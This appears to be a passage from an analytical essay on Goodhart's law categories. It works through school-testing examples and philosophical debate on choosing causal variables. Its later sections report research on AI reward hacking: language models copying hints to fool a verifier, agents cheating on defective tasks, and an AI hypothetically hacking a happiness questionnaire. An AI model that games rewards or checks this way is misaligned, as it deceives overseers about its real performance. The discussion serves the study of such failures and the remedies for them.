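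The best reply to the premise about choosing variables is that, although analysts can choose different graphs, every correct graph that can represent an act must show the same effect of that act on the goal. For example, a graph would be wrong if it predicted that typing in higher scores improves reading.

Eberhardt asks how far the possibility of intervening, or a preference for simpler systems, can help us choose between such descriptions. The interventions available at the school support the description in terms of skill and score. Anyone with access to the records can change a score without changing skill, but hardly anyone could change a score without changing the discrepancy.

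### Three kinds of dependence

"The label depends on the model" can mean three things.

If the label changes with the assumed causal model, that may mean the label depends on facts about causes, as it does for the typed scores. A medical diagnosis also changes with the cause of the illness, but it still describes the patient.

The claim that a Goodhart failure's classification depends on the assumed causal model may mean that the label depends on ignorance of the actual causal structure. Two analysts with the same records might guess different causal graphs and so label the failure differently, but an experiment could show that one of them was wrong.

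It may also mean that the label depends on the choice of description. In that case, analysts can agree about every fact, including how every possible experiment would come out, and still give different labels. The two analysts of the misread answer sheets agreed in this way, but one called the failure noise and the other called it a change in the relation between skill and scores. Similarly, a parent and a head teacher who know exactly what a dishonest teacher did may label the failure differently because they disagree about whether the teacher is part of the school.

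The claim that the categories are mechanisms in the world is in doubt only when the label depends on how the situation is described. A practical test for this is whether the two sides of a dispute expect the same result from every experiment. In many disputes about labels, they don't. For example, the two graphs for Wadlow's height imply different results from a treatment that only adds height, so people who disagree about the graphs disagree about a fact.

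### Whether causes depend on the variable set

This separation of facts from descriptions would be hard to maintain if causation depended on the choice of variables. The philosopher James Woodward defines causes by what would happen under interventions. His original definition made one variable a cause of another with respect to a set of variables. *Interventionism Defended* (McCain, 2015) describes the dispute that followed.

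Michael Strevens objected that this definition makes causes relative to a person's perspective. Woodward replied that X is a cause of Y, without qualification, if at least one set of variables correctly represents it as a cause. The reply works only if adding variables can never turn a cause into a non-cause.

Strevens argued that adding a variable to a causal model can change whether one thing counts as a cause of another. Suppose an experimenter makes people drink more bottled water by feeding them salty food, and heart disease increases. If the only variables are water and heart disease, Strevens says, salty food counts as a proper intervention on water, so water counts as a cause of heart disease. Adding a variable for hardened arteries shows that the salt caused the heart disease, and water no longer counts as a cause.

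McCain sides with Woodward and rejects the inference that a variable is no longer a cause if we lose an intervention on it. Woodward's definition of an intervention supports McCain, because it excludes any method that affects the outcome by a route that bypasses the variable being changed. Salt hardens arteries whether or not the experimenter's model includes them, so feeding people salt was never a proper intervention on water. A school could make the same mistake if it raised scores through tutoring, saw pupils read better, and concluded that higher scores improve reading.

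*Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) argues that Woodward should have kept the original relative definition. Exercise warms the body directly but also makes a person sweat, which cools it. If the two effects cancel, changing the amount of exercise would change body temperature only if the person were prevented from sweating. Knowing that exercise is "a cause" of temperature in some larger set of variables doesn't help anyone control temperature until they know about the sweating.

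A reading programme could work the same way. Suppose its phonics lessons add a point of skill, but it also removes a point by taking up time when pupils used to read for pleasure. Every correct graph that includes the programme and skill will show that the programme, as the school ran it, had no net effect on reading skill. Only a graph that also includes reading time shows that the school could gain a point by protecting that time. People using different graphs can therefore agree about an act's effect on the goal and still give different advice about what to do next.

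Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, also argues that Woodward's approach lacks effective constraints on which variables to use. The approach therefore either cannot prefer the high-level explanations of sciences such as psychology and economics to lower-level ones, or favors explanations that are too high-level, on her account.

Others have proposed constraints on the choice of variables. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* lists Woodward among the philosophers and practitioners who restrict which variables count as causes, because interventions on some variables give misleading causal information. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from*, a forum post, calls a variable well chosen if changing it has the same effect however the change is made at a lower level of detail. Answer length fails this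 test because adding useful detail and adding padding affect quality differently. *A model based approach to the problem of variable choice* puts more weight on practical limits, justifying choices by what researchers can measure and model. By that standard, a school that can't measure test technique has a good reason to leave it out of its model, though technique will still affect its students' scores.

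These constraints narrow the choice but leave more than one option. In *Causation*, Spohn concludes that the objectivity of causation "must be constructively earned" rather than taken for granted. For the Goodhart categories, that means checking which contrasts between them still hold under a different description.

### Causal and non-causal failure

The contrast between causal and non-causal failure holds up well if the analyst states it as a comparison of two averages. The first is the average value of the goal among cases that already had a given proxy value, and the second is its average among cases that someone brought to that proxy value by a particular act. If the second is lower, the act did worse than selection would have.

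Four examples from earlier sections show how this works. The first column of numbers is what a straight line through the ordinary records predicts.

| Example | Predicted from ordinary records | Average among cases found there | Average among cases put there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing in a score of 4, if skill causes the score | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Choosing a pupil who scored 8, with some misread sheets | 4 | 0.1 | nobody intervened |
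| Inducing the growth disorder, average height 6 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Adding height alone, up to 5, in the disorder graph | 2.5 | −1.5 | 2.5 |

A drop from the first number to the second is the extremal part of the failure, and a drop from the second to the third is the causal part. Adding variables to the graph doesn't change either average. Typing in a 4 leaves average skill at 0 whether the graph has two variables or twenty.

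When the coach induces the disorder, Manheim and Garrabrant's definition makes the failure causal, because the coach intervened on a shared cause of height and ability. The comparison makes the whole failure extremal, because people who already have a height of 6 are just as bad at basketball and choosing them would have been no better. The failure also isn't causal under the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, since sampling doesn't make it disappear. The treatment that adds height alone does as well as the straight line predicts, even though people who already have that height are poor players.

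The analyst must still specify the act and the population being compared, as the cases of the inspector and the empty inbox showed. These are choices of description, but they can be stated in a sentence, and two people who make the same choices can reasonably disagree about the averages only if they lack data.

### Regressional and extremal failure

The contrast between regressional and extremal failure is less clearly a feature of the world. Demski and Garrabrant relate it to the difference between interpolation (predicting within the range of the data) and extrapolation (predicting beyond it), but that range depends on who collected the data.

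Suppose two schools use the same scanner, which misreads one sheet in a hundred. The first has records for 200 pupils, and the second has records for 100,000, about 30 of whom scored between 7.5 and 8.5. Both admit a pupil who scored 8. The first school extrapolates from its records and expects a skill of 4. The second can look up its earlier high scorers and expects about 0.1. If the pupil turns out to be an average reader, only the first school has had an extremal failure, although the pupils, the test and the scanner are the same.

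The label depends on what the school did not know, rather than on what the analyst does not know. An analyst can establish what records a school had. The label therefore describes a relation between the world and the optimizer's data, not only the analyst's model.

The choice of scale is a purer case of dependence on description, because changing the scale changes nothing about the pupils. With normal noise, each extra point of score goes with an extra half point of skill at every score level. If the school reports percentiles instead, moving from the 50th to the 51st goes with 0.02 points of skill, and moving from the 98th to the 99th goes with 0.19. The relation now bends sharply near the top, and an analyst might suspect a change in regime. On a scale that stretched out the highest scores, each of the last few points would go with almost no extra skill.

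A reversal, by contrast, remains under any change of scale that keeps the scores in the same order. If pupils who scored 8 read worse than those who scored 4, converting the scores to percentiles doesn't change that. The claim that the goal starts to fall as the proxy rises is therefore more robust than the claim that the relation changes, though it doesn't establish whether rare large errors or something else caused the fall.

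Even the claim that the optimizer's model was wrong may need qualifying. McDonald argues in *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation* that a causal model is accurate only relative to a space of possibilities. A scout's linear model of ability as a function of height may be accurate for ordinary players' heights and badly wrong for Wadlow's. Whether the scout had a bad model or used a good one outside its range depends on which heights the model was meant to cover. Manheim and Garrabrant's two kinds of extremal failure, model insufficiency and change in regime, differ in roughly this way.

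El-Mhamdi and Hoang avoid most of these difficulties by classifying outcomes. Whether further selection is useless or harmful depends on the joint distribution of proxy and goal, so analysts who draw different causal arrows for the same distribution get the same answer. But this classification doesn't explain why the proxy failed. A school, for example, would want to know whether a harmful effect came from a faulty scanner or from pupils who cheat.

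### Whether regressional failure is Goodhart's law

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* makes the more basic objection that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all, because selecting on a merely noisy measure doesn't make the measure any worse. The post considers two broader definitions of the law that might include regressional failure. The first covers any case in which optimizing an imperfect proxy often fails to optimize the goal. The second covers only failures beyond the "irreducible error" from the imperfect correlation. The post favors the second, which excludes regressional failure, with a possible exception for cases in which even highly correlated variables diverge more than people naively expect.

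In the school with normal noise, selecting on scores misses many of the best readers, which the broader definition counts as a Goodhart failure. Pupils who score 4 have an average skill of only 2, but the narrower definition doesn't count this gap as a failure because 2 is the average predicted from the records.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart failure as a collapse of the statistical relationship between goal and proxy. Selecting hard on scores does lower their correlation with skill, so the regressional category might seem to fit this definition. The objector anticipates this defense and doubts that Garrabrant had that effect in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant also acknowledge in a footnote that their categories don't match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because nobody had defined the earlier terms formally. Manheim replied to the post mostly by pointing to later work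 and didn't defend the regressional category directly.

A remark in *Goodhart Taxonomy* supports the objection: whenever people do anything other than what best serves their goal, "you could view it as them optimizing some kind of proxy". A category that can apply to every imperfect action is closer to a baseline, the shortfall to expect before looking for anything else. It doesn't identify a particular way for a measure to fail.

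But that baseline depends on the choice of variables. In the earlier school example, test technique accounts for 0.6 of the noise. If the school can't measure technique, it should expect any pupil who scores 4 to have a skill of 2. If it can, it should expect a skill of about 2.9 for a pupil with that score and average technique, and about 1.4 for one whose technique added 2 points. Measuring technique as well as the score makes some of the previously irreducible error reducible, so a definition that subtracts irreducible error has to specify which measurements the school had.

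## Diagnosing a failure when the causal graph is uncertain

People usually diagnose a failure because they want to fix it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* gives this as the reason to learn the taxonomy, since each category implies a different remedy. Garrabrant's advice in *Goodhart Taxonomy* is roughly this:

| Diagnosis | Advice |
|---|---|
| Regressional | Still choose the highest proxy value, and look for a proxy more closely correlated with the goal |
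| Causal | Choose among existing cases instead of changing the proxy, or first check that the proxy causes the goal |
| Extremal | Choose a high proxy value, but not one so high that conditions differ greatly from those in the data |
| Adversarial | Keep the proxy secret |

Garrabrant has the least confidence in secrecy, which might work on employees but probably not on a superintelligent AI. The post's only other idea for dealing with adversaries is to pick a very simple proxy and optimize it so hard that adversaries have little influence on the result, and Garrabrant warns that this is not a good plan.

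Analysts who draw different graphs may therefore recommend different remedies, and some of these remedies conflict. For example, one analyst might advise a school to choose the highest score, while another might advise the school to avoid it.

### When the remedy doesn't fit the failure

Suppose the school wants to send one of its 1,000 pupils to a reading competition. For extremal failures, Garrabrant suggests quantilization, which here means choosing a pupil at random from, say, the top tenth of scores instead of taking the top scorer. The table compares this with two other plans, first with normal noise and then with the scanner that misreads one sheet in a hundred.

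| Plan | Average skill, normal noise | Average skill, misread sheets |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the top scorer | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Choose at random from the top tenth | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Retest the top ten and choose the best second score | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Picking the top scorer is the right choice if the failure is regressional but a terrible one if it is extremal. Quantilizing loses about a point of skill if the noise is normal and gains a point if it isn't, so the head would have reason to prefer the top scorer only if normal noise seemed at least about 50% likely. Retesting does better than both plans in both cases, and it requires giving ten pupils one extra test.

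Caution doesn't help when scores are typed in directly. If skill causes the score, typing in a 2 instead of a 4 still leaves the pupil's skill unchanged. The head is less disappointed only because they expected less. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, Manheim makes a similar point about AI systems designed to minimize their impact. Such a system estimates its impact with the same causal model that led to the mistake, so it will overlook the same effects. Manheim regards regressional and extremal failures as mistakes of over-optimization that similar precautions should address. On that view, confusing those two is less serious than missing a causal failure.

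Selecting instead of intervening prevents the typed-score failure, but it does nothing about the scanner's errors and little about a publisher that filters its programmes before the school chooses.

A scanner misreads sheets whatever the pupils know, so keeping the metric secret won't reduce its errors. Secrecy also has drawbacks. Manheim (2020) warns in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that people may see a secret metric as unfair, that secrecy weakens motivation if they don't understand the goal, and that they gradually work out what earns a reward. A school that kept its metric secret because it mistook noise for cheating would face these problems without any benefit.

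The opposite mistake is to treat an adversary as noise. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* points out that precautions against random errors will probably fail if somebody is choosing the errors. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) makes a related distinction between an agent that works within a fixed evaluation system and one that also makes its output harder to assess. Better evaluation helps in the first case. The paper offers only conjectures about the second, but a developer who adds more checks of the same kind in the second case could well gain less than expected.

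### The price of one mistake

Suppose the head can send the competition either a pupil who scored 4 or a pupil picked at random whose record the head has changed to a 4. As before, the pupil who earned the score has an average skill of 2 under every graph, while the other averages 2 if the score causes skill and 0 if it doesn't. If the head gives probability p to the graph in which the score causes skill, the changed record is worth

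p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p.

With the 30% used earlier, this is 0.6, so intervening yields 1.4 fewer points of skill on average than selecting. Selecting is at least as good for every value of p, so the head can choose correctly without knowing the graph.

A head who wants to improve the reading of pupils already at the school has a harder problem, because selection improves nobody's reading. Typing in a 4 still adds 2p points on average. If extra tuition reliably adds 1 point at the same cost, typing in a 4 is better only when p is above 0.5. When p is 0.3, the head should choose tuition, because typing in a 4 would add only 0.6 points on average.

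A head who learned the graph first would now type in scores 30% of the time, gaining 2 points, and choose tuition the other 70%, gaining 1. The average gain is 1.3 points, so the information is worth up to 0.3 points per pupil. The trial on 25 pupils described earlier would provide almost all of that benefit. If the head gave the favourable graph only a 1% chance, the information would be worth 0.01 points per pupil, and the trial would probably be a waste of time.

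### Tests that separate the labels

*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests selecting on one proxy, then estimating the goal with a second proxy whose errors are independent. Machine learning developers do this when they hold out test data. If the noise is normal, pupils who scored 4 on the first test average 2 on a second, which is their true average skill. Pupils who scored 8 on the faulty scanner average about 0.1 on the second test. By comparing these averages across first-test scores, the school can tell whether the shortfall grows steadily as scores rise or skill itself falls.

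However, the two tests' errors must be independent. Suppose that test technique accounts for 0.6 of the noise variance, as in the earlier example, and that both tests reward it equally. Pupils who scored 4 on the first test would then average 3.2 on the second, because technique would still add 1.2 points on average, and the school would overestimate their skill by that amount.

To test whether technique is involved, the school could teach it to randomly chosen pupils for a month. If their scores rise but their reading doesn't improve, technique raises the proxy by a route that bypasses the goal. This assumes that the lessons change nothing else, which is hard to ensure. When Reber and colleagues studied length, they had to rewrite answers twice for this reason. Even if the assumption holds, the result shows only that technique can raise scores, and last year's winners may never have had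 such lessons.

The direct test for a suspected extremal failure is to measure the goal beyond the ordinary range. Listening to two or three pupils who scored 8 would nearly settle whether the straight line continues that far. But to apply the result to future high scorers, the school must assume that they will reach their scores in the same way. A scout who had studied only people with Wadlow's disorder could not assume that other tall players grew tall for the same reason.

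A causal failure shows up in the earlier comparison between cases that already had a proxy value and cases that somebody moved to that value. For a reading programme, that comparison is fair only if the school assigns pupils at random. If keen parents volunteered their children, the programme would look better than it is. The test for an adversarial failure is to remove the reward, as with the cobra breeders, and see whether the behaviour stops.

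All but the last of these tests need some measure of the goal, or at least a proxy with different errors. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this need is unavoidable in a common kind of AI training, where an automatic checker decides whether each answer earns a reward. The checker gives the same rewards whether all the answers it accepts are correct or some are wrong, so the training records look the same in both cases, and no monitor that uses only those records can tell the cases apart.

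For the same reason, a remedy that makes wrong answers rarer in one case could make correct answers rarer in another with identical records. Penalizing the model for large changes, a standard remedy for extremal failures, therefore isn't guaranteed to help.

Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence, using a checker that tested only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that ended correctly but was otherwise wrong, so copying the hint earned the reward. After ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers revealed whether accepted answers were truly correct and used this to adjust the training, 97.2% were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of accepted answers still resulted in 95.2% being correct. Unlike real audits, these made no mistakes, but the result suggests that a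 modest amount of information about the goal can be far more useful than a complete record of the proxy.

### Knowing what the action does

People can often choose an action without knowing the whole causal graph. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* treats inferring the causal diagram as a step towards the agent's final inference, which is what action to take. One of its examples is the search for drugs against amyloid plaques, which may be a symptom of Alzheimer's disease rather than a cause. A trial that gives such a drug to randomly chosen patients and then tests their memory shows whether the drug helps, even if the plaques' causal role is unknown. But if the drug doesn't help, researchers still need to know why before they choose the next one.

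A commenter on *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* proposed having an AI explain how its plan will affect the proxy. If people measure happiness with an online questionnaire and the AI plans to hack into it, they can reject the plan without understanding how the hack works or what causes happiness. Manheim replied that people often don't understand a domain well enough for this. That seems right for subtle side effects, but in the questionnaire case people only need to know about one causal link, from the hack to the questionnaire results, to reject the plan.

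*Reward Bias Substitution* formalizes this idea for developers who remove one bias, such as a preference for long answers, from a reward model. The fix may succeed, shift the problem to another bias, or go too far and make answers worse. The paper constructs cases in which these outcomes produce identical results on the developers' evaluation data, even if the developers know the true quality of every answer in it. The cases differ only in the language model later trained with the reward model. Developers can tell the outcomes apart by measuring the trained model's true quality and how much its other suspect features changed. They don't need a full causal graph, but they have to decide which features to watch.

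In the paper's main experiment, a penalty on length shortened a language model's answers from 204 to 170 tokens on average, as intended. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, but its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, while its average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The diagnosis may also have been wrong, because the reward model was one of the newer ones that, according to Fein and colleagues, already tended to penalize long solutions to mathematics problems.

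### Manheim's warning

Manheim doubts that people can follow Garrabrant's advice to check the causal link first. He argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomized trials don't reveal causal structure well unless they test every combination of factors. A trial of a reading programme with ten optional parts would have to test 1,024 versions.

Testing one part at a time can mislead. Suppose phonics lessons raise reading skill by one point if pupils keep their free reading time and lower it by one point if they lose that time. A trial in schools that protect free reading would find a gain of one point. If another school then cut free reading to make room for the lessons, its pupils would get worse at reading.

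The objection is weaker against a school that tests the exact timetable it plans to use. A trial comparing a group on the new timetable with a group on the old one measures the combined effect of lessons and lost reading time without separating them.

But the result of such a trial may not hold when the school extends the programme to everyone. If typing in a 4 moves 25 pupils into better reading groups, they may gain 2 points each. If the head types in a 4 for every pupil, the whole school is in the top group, and the teachers may have to slow down. Manheim expects causal mistakes by AI systems to appear when developers fully deploy the systems, not in limited tests beforehand. For effects that depend on scale, a gradual rollout with repeated measurements of the goal is a better safeguard than one small trial.

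In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim recommends that people who have to choose a metric anyway begin by working out the causal structure of the system and agreeing on the goal, then propose several metrics, imagine how each could fail, and review the chosen ones regularly. Where the causes are unclear, he suggests combining measures of different parts of the system, which limits how much any one measure can distort it. This works only if the measures have different weaknesses, so adding tests in more subjects doesn't help if pupils cheat on tests.

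Several of his other suggestions make a metric harder to exploit, including random weights and weights chosen after the results are in. These may seem unfair to the people being measured, and choosing weights later delays feedback, which makes it less useful. He also suggests setting a standard to reach instead of a number to maximize, but notes that after regulators capped the hours that airline crews could work, airlines tried to get as close to the cap as possible.

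People can also use a metric only to detect problems, with no reward attached, but its use may change. The phonics check for young pupils in the UK began as a way to find children at risk of reading difficulties and became a way to judge teachers and schools.

### Remedies for reward hacking chosen by cause

Recent work on reward hacking often starts by diagnosing the failure, but rarely uses Garrabrant's categories. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), for example, sorts cases by what the AI exploits, such as surface features of an answer, the evaluator, or the tests and logs around it. Developers can use this classification to decide where to look for a fix, whichever Goodhart label applies.

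Fein and colleagues sort biases in reward models by whether a simple fix works. The fix removes the direction for a feature, such as length, from a model's internal activations. It reduced biases related to length, expressions of uncertainty and the position of an answer. When reward models chose the best of 64 solutions to mathematics problems, the fix for length raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The fix failed for sycophancy because it couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other harm. Because this diagnosis depends largely on trying the fix, it can't help much in deciding which fix to try.

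*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) comes closer to testing the value of a causal diagnosis. It separates features that should affect an answer's quality from features that shouldn't, and trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ in one or the other. Every version that included pairs with irrelevant differences, marked as ties, outperformed the version trained only on relevant differences. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) refines the approach by choosing the ties expected to most reduce reliance on irrelevant features. But somebody has to sort the features first, and the 2025 paper acknowledges that changing one kind can change the other. For instance, adding useful detail makes an answer longer.

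*Countdown-Code* (2026) compares remedies in a test environment with a deliberate loophole. All of them kept hacking below 20%, but only two preserved performance on the real task. One penalized each hack that a detector caught. The other removed examples of hacking from the fine-tuning data used before reinforcement learning, which kept hacking near zero and gave a true reward of about 0.78. This supports the diagnosis that the model had learned to hack from those examples. But the penalty also worked, and it required only a way to detect hacking, without knowing its cause.

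*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) tested a different diagnosis, that agents cheat partly because they have no accepted way to report a defective task. A short instruction not to cheat left some hacking in six of eight models. A formal policy reduced the overall rate to 9.7%, and combining a policy with a reporting channel eliminated hacking in six of the eight.

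These results show that remedies aimed at a plausible cause can work well, but they leave open whether the four Goodhart labels would have helped anyone find those remedies. The largest improvement was in the experiment by Moya and colleagues, and it came from checking correctness directly.

### A procedure for uncertain graphs

An analyst who can't be sure of the graph can still use the labels, in four steps.

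1. State the graph with the label. "Causal" becomes "causal, if the programme taught test technique and technique doesn't improve reading". The statement should also say whose goal the proxy was meant to serve and at what values people had observed the link.
2. Draw the strongest rival graph, meaning the most plausible one that fits the same records and would lead to a different remedy. Relabel the failure under it. Rivals that lead to the same remedy don't matter for the decision.
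3. Work out what each available remedy would do to the goal under both graphs, and prefer one that does well under both.
4. If no remedy does, run the test on which the two graphs disagree most, provided the answer is worth more than the test costs.

Suppose that in the school's original choice among twenty reading programmes, the winning class scored 3 points above the average class. One analyst thinks that real reading gains, technique and luck all affect scores and vary equally between classes. On that assumption, each contributed an average of 1 point to the lead. The rival analyst leaves out technique and attributes 1 point to real reading gains and 2 to luck.

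Trying the winning programme on a new class with the same test will show the true gain in reading only if the rival explanation is right. In that case, the new class will score about 1 point above average. If technique matters, it will score about 2 points above average, and the school will think the programme twice as good as it is.

A better remedy is to try the best few programmes on new classes and have an outside examiner listen to the pupils read. Luck in the first results won't carry over to new classes, and test technique helps little with reading aloud, so the winning programme should show a gain of about 1 point under either graph. This remedy also works if the failure is extremal, because the examiner doesn't use the trick questions that decided the highest marks. If the new classes also take the old test, the gap between the two results will show how much technique contributed.

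A publisher that learned about the examiner might train pupils to read aloud impressively without understanding the text. If the school suspects this, it should also ask the pupils about what they have read and change the passages every year.
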